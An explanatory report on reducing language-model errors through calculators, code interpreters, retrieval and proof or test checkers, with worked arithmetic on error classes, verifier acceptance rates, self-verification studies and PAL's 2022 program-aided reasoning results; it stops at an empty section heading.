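# Tools, retrieval and formal checkers as ways to cut AI errors without scaling the model

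## Why model errors fall slowly and what an outside check offers

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes its answers one token at a time. These models make mistakes when they answer questions, write software and work through mathematics. Developers can reduce the mistakes by scaling the model up, or training a larger network on more text with more computing power ("compute"). They can also connect the model to outside programs such as a calculator, an interpreter that runs code, a search engine over documents, or a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Scaling tends to reduce many kinds of error gradually, while an outside program may remove one kind almost completely but leave most others unchanged.

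### Nines and power laws

Engineers count reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, so each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Going from two nines to three is hard to notice on a single question but matters a great deal on a long job. Suppose a job has a hundred steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of its jobs, and a model at 99.9% finishes about 90%.

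The usual description of how error falls with scale is a power law:

E = A × C^(−α)

Here E is the error, C is the compute, A is a constant and α (alpha) is the scaling exponent. To divide the error by k, a developer has to multiply the compute by k^(1/α). A cancels out, so this factor depends only on α. Each additional nine of reliability divides the error by 10, so it always multiplies the compute by 10^(1/α).

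Before today's chatbots, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found the same pattern in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, and error followed a power law in all four fields. The measured exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, while earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. In translation, where error was the share of tokens the network got wrong, the exponent was about 0.128, so a tenfold cut in error would require roughly 65 million times as much data. Better network designs lowered the whole curve, which means a smaller A in the formula, but did not appear to change its slope, α.

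### What a small exponent costs

The best-known exponents for language models come from a 2020 study at OpenAI by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who related a model's training loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) to its size, data and compute. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, quote the exponents as 0.075 for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. From these they conclude that raising the models to the reliability science needs is intractable. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, put the typical range at 0.05 to 0.10 and note that at 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources.

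All three come from computational physics and use numerical simulation as their standard of comparison. The comparison includes Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling and are already regarded by physicists as slow to converge.

| Exponent | Where it occurs | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | typical grid simulation | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
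| 0.5 | Monte Carlo sampling | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | language-model loss, upper end | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | language-model loss against compute | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, reports that doubling the number of parameters lowers a model's loss by only about 5%, and that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The textbook attributes the scaling law's influence to its regularity over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers use cheap models to forecast the performance of an expensive one.

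One criticism of the argument is that these exponents are small only because the formula leaves something out. Many researchers write the law with a floor, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that would remain after unlimited scaling, a floor that Succi and his co-authors call the "pedestal". When the floor has its own term, the exponent for the loss above it is much larger, around 1/3 in the "Chinchilla" study that DeepMind published in 2022. Succi and his co-authors accept that the floor exists but argue that the steeper exponent does not help. If the floor makes up a fraction p of the starting loss, that exponent no longer determines how fast the total loss falls once the scale N passes ((1 − p)/p)^3. This happens at N = 729 for a floor of 10% and at about a million for a floor of 1%. Present models are far beyond either point, so their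 total loss still falls slowly.

The algebra is correct, but it counts the floor as error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes the floor as the uncertainty about the output that nothing in the input resolves. Most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways, and a model that spreads its predictions over them is not making a mistake. The part above the floor is a better candidate for error. At an exponent of 1/3, cutting that part tenfold takes about a thousand times the parameters and a thousand times the data. Training compute grows roughly as the product of the two, so it rises about a millionfold. That is far less than a ten-billionfold increase, but still a lot of compute for one more nine of reliability.

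### Training loss and wrong answers

A more basic objection is that users care about how many answers are wrong, not about the model's loss, which is the average over a text of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Coveney and Succi conceded much of this in 2025. They called the loss a "pseudo-metric", since a slightly wrong guess at the next word often has no consequence, and pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. The reply in the 2026 paper is that the objection concerns consistency (whether the error goes to zero in the limit), while their complaint concerns efficiency (how fast it falls per unit of resources), and a small exponent means poor efficiency either way.

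That reply settles how fast the loss falls, but how fast wrong answers fall has to be measured, and the measurements disagree. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance followed a clean linear trend with pretraining loss in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Forecasting is difficult partly because small models score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard law, fitted to small models, that was used to forecast the score of a model with a thousand times the compute of the largest of them. The larger model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, which was 13 percentage points above the forecast.

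A team at Apple found more order. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy Q to compute directly:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

When accuracy (Q) is close to 1, −log(Q) almost equals the error rate, 1 − Q, so in that range this is the power law for errors that the argument about nines depends on. The researchers' fits predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about two percentage points on average. The researchers assume no floor on the error rate, though they add that wrongly labelled or ambiguous test questions can create one.

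*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same kind of curve to GSM8K results from Pythia, an older family of open models, and did include a floor. For a single attempt at each problem, the exponent was about 0.12, and the fitted floor implies that the success rate levels off near 14% however much compute is used. Yet Majumdar notes that frontier models are now close to perfect on grade-school mathematics, so the floor evidently came from the Pythia models and their training recipe rather than from the task. Krajewski and colleagues also warn that their curves describe pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, and that later stages of training can reshape the results. The small exponents are therefore good evidence of how much extra compute helps under a fixed recipe, but much weaker evidence of what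 next year's models will get wrong.

Engineering experience broadly suggests the same thing, independently of these fits. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress in that field as a "march of nines" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." He thought his team had gone through two or three nines in about five years.

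This is an engineer's observation, not a scaling law. Karpathy did not define a unit of work, and he was unsure of the number of nines. The pattern he described is also much more favorable than a power law. If each nine takes a constant amount of work, the third takes as much as the second. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.1, the third would take ten billion times as much as the second. One likely reason for the difference is that engineers look for particular situations in which the car fails and fix those, rather than only adding compute.

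### Errors that can leave the curve

A calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly whether the request comes from a small model or a very large one. Tools like this might therefore cut some errors to nearly zero at once, at any model size, while other errors keep falling slowly as models grow.

Answering that question requires sorting errors by cause. Suppose a nurse asks a model what a 7.5% pay rise would do to the annual salary at her grade. The model might recall the pay scale incorrectly, multiply the right salary incorrectly, or misread the question and calculate the monthly figure. The nurse sees a wrong number in each case, but the three mistakes belong to different error classes, which are groups of mistakes with the same cause. An external check is a procedure outside the model that computes, looks up or verifies part of an answer. Each check acts on only some error classes,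 so its value to the nurse depends on how many of the wrong answers come from those classes.

Outside programs do three different jobs under that name, and they go wrong in different ways.

A calculator or code interpreter does a step in the model's place. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that contains the numbers and the operation. The program runs it, and the result goes back into the model's context, the text that the model reads as it writes. The model still chooses which numbers to send, so if it sends last year's salary instead of this year's, the arithmetic will be correct but the answer will be wrong.

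Retrieval supplies information that the model lacks, by fetching documents or records when the question arrives. If the hospital changed its pay scale after the model's training ended, the new figure is nowhere in the model, and a larger model trained on the same text would not have it either. Majumdar gives this idea a mathematical form. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

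where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the input X resolves. He proves that no model of any size can exceed the ceiling. The gap below perfect reliability then splits in two. Further context could close one part, as when a document answers a factual question. The other part is subjective, as in judging a poem, and no context closes it. Arithmetic and formal proofs have no gap at all, because the question already determines the answer.

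Majumdar lists calculators alongside retrieval as sources of extra context that raise the ceiling, but his own theorem suggests they belong in separate categories. Extra context raises the ceiling only if it carries information about the answer that the input did not already contain. Retrieval raises the ceiling by supplying such information. A calculator only helps the model reach the existing ceiling, because two numbers already determine their product. A larger model could therefore in principle learn to do without the calculator, but no amount of scaling can replace a document the model has never seen.

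A proof checker or a set of software tests accepts or rejects a finished answer without adding any steps or facts to it. Majumdar shows that verification can slow the build-up of errors in a long output, but his proof assumes an ideal verifier that both finds and corrects mistakes. An ordinary proof checker only rejects a faulty proof, and the model has to try again. Majumdar expects checking along the way to work for code, where syntax and types often expose a mistake close to where it occurs, but to be useless for poetry, where a word's value depends on lines not yet written.

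A checker can only choose among the answers it receives, so its value depends on whether the model ever produces a right one. The Pythia experiments give some idea of the possible gain. Schaeffer and colleagues also scored the models on many attempts per problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The fitted floor had practically vanished by about 100 attempts, and at 10,000 attempts the exponent had risen from about 0.12 to 0.375. On their logarithmic scale, a tenfold improvement would then take under 500 times the compute instead of roughly 180 million times, not counting the compute for the extra attempts. These are old models and easy problems, and the score assumes that something can tell the right attempt from the thousands of wrong ones. The experiment used an answer key for this, but in practice an external check would have to do it.

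## How much a check that removes one kind of error improves the whole

Suppose nurses at a hospital ask a model 10,000 questions about pay, and it gets 1,000 of them wrong. It makes an arithmetic mistake in 400 of those cases, recalls the wrong pay scale in 300, and misreads the question in 300. These figures are invented, but they are enough to work out how much a calculator could reduce the errors.

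### The error that remains

If every wrong answer belongs to exactly one error class, the total error E is a sum over the classes:

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Each term is the share of all answers that one class spoils. A tool that acts on one class leaves the other terms alone. Let c be the tool's coverage, the share of all errors that it is able to prevent or detect, and let s be the share of those that it removes in practice. The residual error, which remains with the tool in place, is

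E′ = E × (1 − c × s)

Arithmetic accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points, so c is 0.4. If the calculator removes 99% of the arithmetic errors, the residual error is 6.04%, a gain of about a fifth of a nine. A flawless calculator would leave 6%, so perfecting it would gain almost nothing. To gain a whole nine, c × s has to reach 0.9, so the hospital's tools must together cover at least nine tenths of the errors. Computer engineers know this relationship as Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

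In practice, the sum needs two adjustments. A tool can introduce its own kind of error, such as badly formed requests, which adds a term to the sum. One answer can also contain two mistakes, and correcting the arithmetic does not fix an answer based on the wrong pay scale. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that when an answer is right only if every step is right, the sum is an upper limit on the total error. If the three kinds of mistake in the example occurred independently, the total error would be 9.7% and the calculator would reduce it to 5.9%, so the simple sum is close enough. The sum is not close enough on hard tasks. If each kind of mistake were ten times as common, the total error would be 71%, and the calculator would reduce it only to 51%.

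### What the gain is worth in compute

Cutting the error from 10% to 6.04% divides it by about 1.66. If error falls as a power law in compute with exponent α, achieving the same reduction by scaling takes 1.66^(1/α) times as much compute. The table gives this compute multiplier for the calculator, for a retrieval system that removes 99% of the recall errors, and for both together.

| Tools in use | Residual error | Nines gained | Equivalent compute, α = 0.1 | Equivalent compute, α = 0.3 |
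|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 6.04% | 0.22 | 155 times | 5 times |
| Retrieval | 7.03% | 0.15 | 34 times | 3 times |
| Both | 3.07% | 0.51 | about 134,000 times | 51 times |

The exponent matters far more than the quality of the calculator. At 0.1, a simple program replaces an enormous training run, while at 0.3 it replaces roughly one generation of ordinary growth. The amount of compute a tool replaces also depends on which tools are already in place. Retrieval removes the same 2.97 percentage points of error whether or not the hospital already has a calculator. Without the calculator, that reduction is equivalent to using 34 times the compute. With it, the figure is about 870 times, because recall errors then make up half of the remaining errors.

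A tool that removes one kind of error gives a one-time improvement. Other kinds of error keep falling with scale as before, so the tool lowers the curve of total error against scale without making it steeper.

That conclusion assumes that all classes share one exponent, which is unlikely. Suppose arithmetic errors fall with an exponent of 0.3 and the others with 0.1. After a thousandfold increase in compute, arithmetic would account for only 0.5 points of a 3.5% error, so the calculator could remove little of it. Suppose instead that the recall errors do not fall at all, because they come from a pay scale newer than the training data, and that all other errors fall with an exponent of 0.1. After the same increase, recall errors would make up 3 points of a 6.5% error, or nearly half. Tools that do a step for the model may therefore become less useful as models grow, while tools that supply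 missing information become more useful.

### Checks that judge a finished answer

A proof checker or a set of software tests can give the wrong verdict on an answer in two ways. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the chance that a wrong answer passes, and r the false rejection rate, the chance that a right answer fails. If the model's own error is e, a share ef of all answers is wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − e)(1 − r) is right and accepted. The error among accepted answers is therefore

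ef / (ef + (1 − e)(1 − r))

Aksu derives the same result from Bayes' rule, using odds. When a check accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by (1 − r)/f. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong (e), and the check accepts 1% of wrong answers (f) and rejects 5% of right ones (r). The odds then rise from 9 to 1 to 855 to 1, and the error rate among accepted answers is about 0.12%. This check adds nearly two nines of reliability, compared with a fifth of a nine for the calculator.

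Unlike the calculator, this check works on every class of error. If it worked on only half of the errors, f would be 1% for that half and 100% for the other. The error rate among accepted answers would then be about 5.6%, hardly better than with the calculator. Making the check perfect on the half it detects would lower the rate only to 5.5%.

A check can miss errors that it doesn't test for. Substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution, but doesn't show that the model omitted −2. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) calls this the "completeness blind spot" and finds it in mathematics, medical diagnosis and the monitoring of AI behavior. The paper is mainly conceptual and its case studies are small, but the point about substitution doesn't depend on them.

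The false acceptance rate also depends on the model. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using the original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them pass the same tests. A hospital that upgrades its model would therefore have to measure f again.

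Adding more checks helps less than the formula suggests, because a wrong answer that passes one check is more likely than average to pass the next. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a model that is right half the time, with checks that each accept 30% of wrong answers. With five independent checks, 99.8% of accepted answers would be correct, but this falls to 95.3% if verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Errors that no check detects also limit the improvement. If they make up half the errors in the pay example, adding more such checks cannot bring the error rate below about 5.3%. Han tested the formulas only on simulated data, but Iyengar's measurements on real judges are broadly consistent with them.

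Those judges were eight AI models grading answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They accepted about 51% of the wrong answers and 93% of the right ones, so keeping only the accepted answers would cut an error rate of 10% to 5.7%. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, so taking the majority of nine verdicts slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, to 53%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method cut that share by a quarter. When repeated verdicts are strongly correlated, Han recommends spending the money on a different kind of check, such as a tool or another family of models.

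### What rejected answers cost

The check with f = 1% and r = 5% rejects 14.4% of all answers, and almost a third of those were right. The hospital can ask the model again, leave the question unanswered or pass it to a person.

Retrying rejected answers can undo the benefit of a check if the model keeps failing on the same questions. If every question has the same 10% chance of a wrong answer, the model needs an average of only 1.17 attempts before the check accepts one, and the error rate among accepted answers stays at 0.12%. But suppose the model always gets nine tenths of the questions right and always gets the other tenth wrong. The error rate after one attempt is still 0.12%, but each retry on a hard question gives the check another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the hospital allows up to ten attempts, the error rate is about 1%. With a hundred it is 6.6%, and with unlimited attempts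 it returns to 10%, the rate without a check.

Real models fall between these cases. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. Iyengar calculates that ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of problems if all were equally hard. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same danger in programming with models of that period. When they penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if they ignored the compute each attempt used. Weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt by retrying, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. They exempt proof checkers, which they treat as never accepting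 a wrong proof, so the only drawback of retrying is the extra compute.

An overly strict check reduces the number of correct answers when it leaves questions unanswered. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repairs real software faults, with a second model judging each repair. With one attempt per fault, the agent fixed 32.5% of the faults without the judge and 25.1% with it, because the judge rejected good repairs and nothing replaced them.

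Checks that a model writes for itself can be even stricter. *Veritas* (2026) reports on systems that generate a checking program for each of 33 command-line tasks. The proposed system accepted only 45% of the known correct solutions, though it rejected 97% of attempts in which the agent had done nothing. The ordinary coding agents accepted even fewer correct solutions, partly because some failed to deliver a working check.

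A developer can often trade wrongly accepted answers for wrongly rejected ones, or the reverse. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid written mathematical proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. The grading prompt also affects accuracy. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), changing only the prompt cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%.

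Which mistake is worse depends on prices. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, adds up the cost of the first answer, the chance and cost of a retry, the chance and cost of human review, and the chance and cost of each kind of failure that gets through. Say that a review costs the hospital $5, a wrong answer that someone acts on costs $200, and the model's own answer costs almost nothing:

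| Arrangement | Review cost per question | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Check that detects half the errors | $0.47 | $10.10 | $10.57 |
| A person handles every question | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Check that works on all errors | $0.72 | $0.20 | $0.92 |

At these prices, the check that detects half the errors is not worth using, because the answers it accepts still need review. They are wrong 5.6% of the time, and a $5 review is worth its cost whenever the chance of a $200 error is above 2.5% ($5 divided by $200). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer.

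The table assumes that the reviewer is always right. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, includes human review in the system whose reliability it measures. This matters here because a reviewer who gets one in twenty of the rejected cases wrong adds 0.72 percentage points of error, about seven times as much as the better check misses.

### Limits set by the task

Some errors lie beyond any check because the question does not settle the answer. Majumdar's reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves, is an attempt to measure this. The proof that no model can exceed the ceiling rests on a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality. A model works only from its input, and processing the input, however cleverly, cannot create information about the answer that the input lacked. In symbols,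 the shortfall is the sum of a resolvable gap, δ_r, which further context could close, and an unresolvable one, δ_u:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The two gaps define three types of task:

- A fully verifiable task has neither gap. Majumdar's examples are arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification.
- An ideally verifiable task has only a resolvable gap. Factual questions and medical diagnosis belong here, as does a question about a new pay scale.
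- An unverifiable task has an unresolvable gap, as creative writing and open-ended advice do.

Theorem 2 shows that extra context raises the ceiling by the information it adds about the answer, divided by the total uncertainty H(Y). The rise can never exceed δ_r, and the ceiling is 1 − δ_u once the model has all the resolvable context. A hospital could in principle work out how much a document system might help before paying for one.

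The theory is hard to use that way. Its ceiling is the share of uncertainty about the answer that the input removes, which is different from the share of answers a model can get right. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand and the input makes one of them 90% likely, the best possible model is right 90% of the time, but the ceiling is 0.53. Majumdar also acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly, and offers benchmark scores as indirect evidence. Top scores have leveled off near the maximum in mathematics and well below it in most writing tests. That fits the theory, but noisy grading of the writing tests would produce the same pattern.

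"Verifiable" also has a special meaning here. An answer is verifiable if the input determines it, even if no one has a way to check it. For example, a complete specification determines whether a program is correct, but the tests may still miss a fault.

The theorem also leaves out how hard a computation is, so it doesn't capture how a calculator helps a model that multiplies badly. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses this weakness in information theory generally. A fixed computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power, although classical measures imply that it cannot. A measure that accounts for the observer's computing power would suit calculators better.

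Proposition 7 concerns the ideal verifier, or oracle, that corrects mistakes while the model writes. Majumdar proves that with the oracle, earlier mistakes add no more error at any later step than they would without it. The proposition does not give the size of any reduction.

The proof also makes a very strong assumption, that the oracle never accepts a mistake, never makes the text worse, and already knows the correct passage, so it could have written the answer itself. If a check missed half the mistakes, those would go on to cause more. A check that sometimes rejected good passages could also trigger a rewrite that introduces a mistake, and the proof would no longer apply.

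### A model as its own checker

One possible substitute for the oracle is to ask the model to check its own answer, which requires no outside program. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage*. Six open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, without seeing the correct answers.

The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their scores imply that they also accepted a little over 80% of their right ones, so a verdict of "correct" carried almost no information. By the formula above, these rates would reduce an error rate of 10% only to about 9%. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

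General leniency does not fully explain this. Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without showing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem from scratch helped little, because in 79% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

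A more specific test worked better. In MirageCheck, the researchers' own method, the model solves the problem again, identifies one visible detail that would distinguish the two answers, and looks for that detail without being told which answer it supports. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 39.5% on average, but the reported scores imply that the model also rejected nearly 40% of its right answers. If 10% of answers were wrong before the check, about 6.6% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

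These models are small, and this kind of question is unusually difficult. In a side comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. Results on text are mixed. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about. On school science questions, basing that confidence on a self-check instead of the average probability of its words cut the error from 36.9% to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the gain was smaller, and a different probability score beat the self-check.

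One problem is that models often do not use their ability to correct mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the success rate at correcting a mistake was on average 64.5% lower when it appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of that difference. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training made even small models much better at judging their own solutions.

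Neither remedy gives the model knowledge it lacks. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and presented them back to the models as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Stronger models make fewer errors, but those can be just as persistent. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), on the American law school admission test, when leading models got a question wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. Majority voting, which also needs no outside source of truth, could therefore correct almost none of their errors. Yin therefore counts a check as objective only if its mistakes have a different origin from the model's. A model that remembers last year's pay scale will approve an answer based on it, however carefully it checks, but comparing the answer with the hospital's current pay table would expose the mistake.

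## Calculators and code execution

A calculator does one calculation at a time, while a code interpreter can carry out a whole procedure, with loops, tables and conditions, once the model has written it as a program. Researchers call this approach program-aided reasoning.

### One problem through the loop

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, illustrate the method with a word problem about how many loaves a bakery has left after it bakes 200, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store.

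The model's prompt contains a few solved examples, which give lines of Python instead of a final answer. Following that pattern, the model writes a program such as this one:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and gets 74. In PAL, the program runs once, at the end, and its result is the answer. Many later systems put the result back into the model's context, so the model can build on it or repair a program that crashed.

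Once the program exists, the calculation can hardly go wrong. Python's whole-number arithmetic is exact at any length, and its ordinary decimals are accurate to about 15 digits. But the model can still make mistakes before that point, including in the program itself. In the paper's illustration, the model without an interpreter answered 62 because it subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them. Its arithmetic was correct (200 − 132 − 6 = 62), so an interpreter given the same formula would have returned the same wrong answer.

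Other mistakes get through in the same way. If the model overlooks the afternoon's sales, the program returns 113. If the store sends back two dozen loaves, the program might add 2 instead of 24. The code can also use the wrong operation. If the bakery needs vans for 74 loaves at 20 to a van, Python's whole-number division gives 3, which leaves 14 loaves behind. None of these mistakes stops the program with an error message, as a misspelled variable name would. Medical calculators likewise return an exact dose for whatever weight the model enters, even if that weight is wrong.

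One PAL experiment shows how much accuracy depends on the way the model writes the program. Gao and colleagues removed the comments from the example programs and replaced meaningful variable names with random characters. The interpreter treats both versions alike, but accuracy on questions about dates and colored objects fell below that of ordinary reasoning in words. The names had helped the model connect each number to the right thing in the question.

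### How well models calculate unaided

How much an interpreter helps depends on how often the model would get the arithmetic wrong without it. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small open models, which had to write the product immediately. The best, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, got 60.8% right, and the worst, Llama-3.2-3B, got 25.0%. Accuracy did not always rise with size, as the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 got 56.4%.

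Nearly half of the problems multiply two two-digit numbers, which raises these averages. Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, solved 40% of these two-digit problems. It solved 18% when one number had three digits, 2.6% when both did, and 0.8% when one had three digits and the other four.

The wrong answers are also hard to spot. The larger Qwen3.5 model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time. A nurse would have little reason to doubt a salary with an error that small.

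Much larger models do better but still fail when the numbers are long enough. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, again without written reasoning. Most solved over 90% of products of two three-digit numbers. With four digits, scores ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, and frontier models could not solve five-digit products.

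Arithmetic errors can therefore fall quickly from one model to the next. GPT-5.2 solved 33.2% of the four-digit products and GPT-5.5 solved 98.5%, more than a fortyfold cut in error. Both scores may be somewhat high, because the researchers discarded responses in which a model reasoned in writing anyway. But this reliability is fragile. The score of 99.3% came from a copy of Qwen3.5-397B the researchers reached through a commercial service. A copy they ran themselves scored 90.6% on the same problems, making about 13 times as many errors. Adding one digit to each number erases the gain, while a calculator handles the longer numbers just as well.

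Models can also multiply step by step in text, as people do on paper, but this takes a lot of text. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight frontier models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all sorted and compared numbers perfectly, and they added well. Only the models that reasoned at length did well on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, and they used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. A tool call for the same calculation takes a few dozen tokens. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not verify that the commercial ones complied, so unaided accuracy may be lower than reported.

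Kreitner and colleagues call tools a crutch. A model has to recognize each calculation, write the request and wait for the result, which takes time and can go wrong. The researchers instead change how the model reads numbers. An ordinary tokenizer splits a long number into several pieces, whereas their BitTokens represent any number as a single token, built from the binary form in which computers store it. Small models trained with these tokens learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. BitTokens are a third way to reduce arithmetic errors, besides scaling and tools, but they don't guarantee correct answers as a calculator does, and existing models would need retraining to use them.

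### What the interpreter added in 2022

PAL's results are dated, since current models solve grade-school problems without help, but they isolate the effect of the interpreter unusually well. Gao and colleagues mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and compared it with published results for other models, which reasoned in words. The second column of scores is for GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K in which they replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits.

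| Model | Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | reasoning in words | 4.1% | – |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | reasoning in words | 17.1% | – |
| PaLM, 540 billion | reasoning in words | 56.9% | – |
| Minerva, 540 billion, trained on mathematics | reasoning in words | 58.8% | – |
| Codex | immediate answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Codex | reasoning in words | 65.6% | 23.1% |
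| Codex | program run by an interpreter | 72.0% | 61.2% |

On the ordinary problems, the interpreter cut Codex's error from 34.4% to 28.0%. That removed about a fifth of the errors, a gain of less than a tenth of a nine. Half of the numbers in GSM8K lie between 0 and 8, and a model seldom gets sums with such small numbers wrong. On the problems with large numbers, the interpreter cut the error by about half, from 76.9% to 38.8%. The same tool had much greater coverage in the second test because arithmetic caused more of the errors.

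Accuracy with the interpreter still fell by 11 points when the numbers were larger. Python adds large numbers as reliably as small ones, so the extra errors must come from something other than the arithmetic. The model may have written a different program, or the question may have stopped making sense, since a random seven-digit number can make a plausible story absurd.

Gao and colleagues emphasize that Codex with an interpreter beat PaLM, a much larger model, by 15 points. But Codex was already almost 9 points ahead when it reasoned in words, so more than half of that lead did not come from the interpreter. Better evidence for the interpreter's value comes from a test in which Codex wrote the program and then had to work out the result itself. Its score on GSM8K dropped from 72.0% to 23.2%, far below its score for reasoning in words, so writing code helped only when the interpreter ran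 it.

A model also needs some coding skill before an interpreter helps. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model that wrote code poorly, reasoning in words worked better than writing programs. Writing programs worked better with its two successors.

Sampling many answers and taking the most common one provides some of the interpreter's benefit without any tool. When Gao and colleagues did this with 40 answers per question, Codex scored 78.0% with reasoning in words and 80.4% with programs, so the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4. Arithmetic slips on small numbers are mostly random, so voting removes most of them, but it requires generating 40 times as many answers.

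Among the other tasks, the largest gains were in counting and bookkeeping. In one task, the model reads a list of objects, such as a chair, two potatoes and three fridges, and counts the vegetables. Codex answered 73.0% correctly when it reasoned in words and 96.7% when it wrote a program. It still had to decide which objects were vegetables, but the program added up the quantities. On questions about rows of colored objects, accuracy with programs stayed close to 100% as the rows grew longer, while accuracy with reasoning in words fluctuated and declined.

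### Solutions that a model could not produce alone

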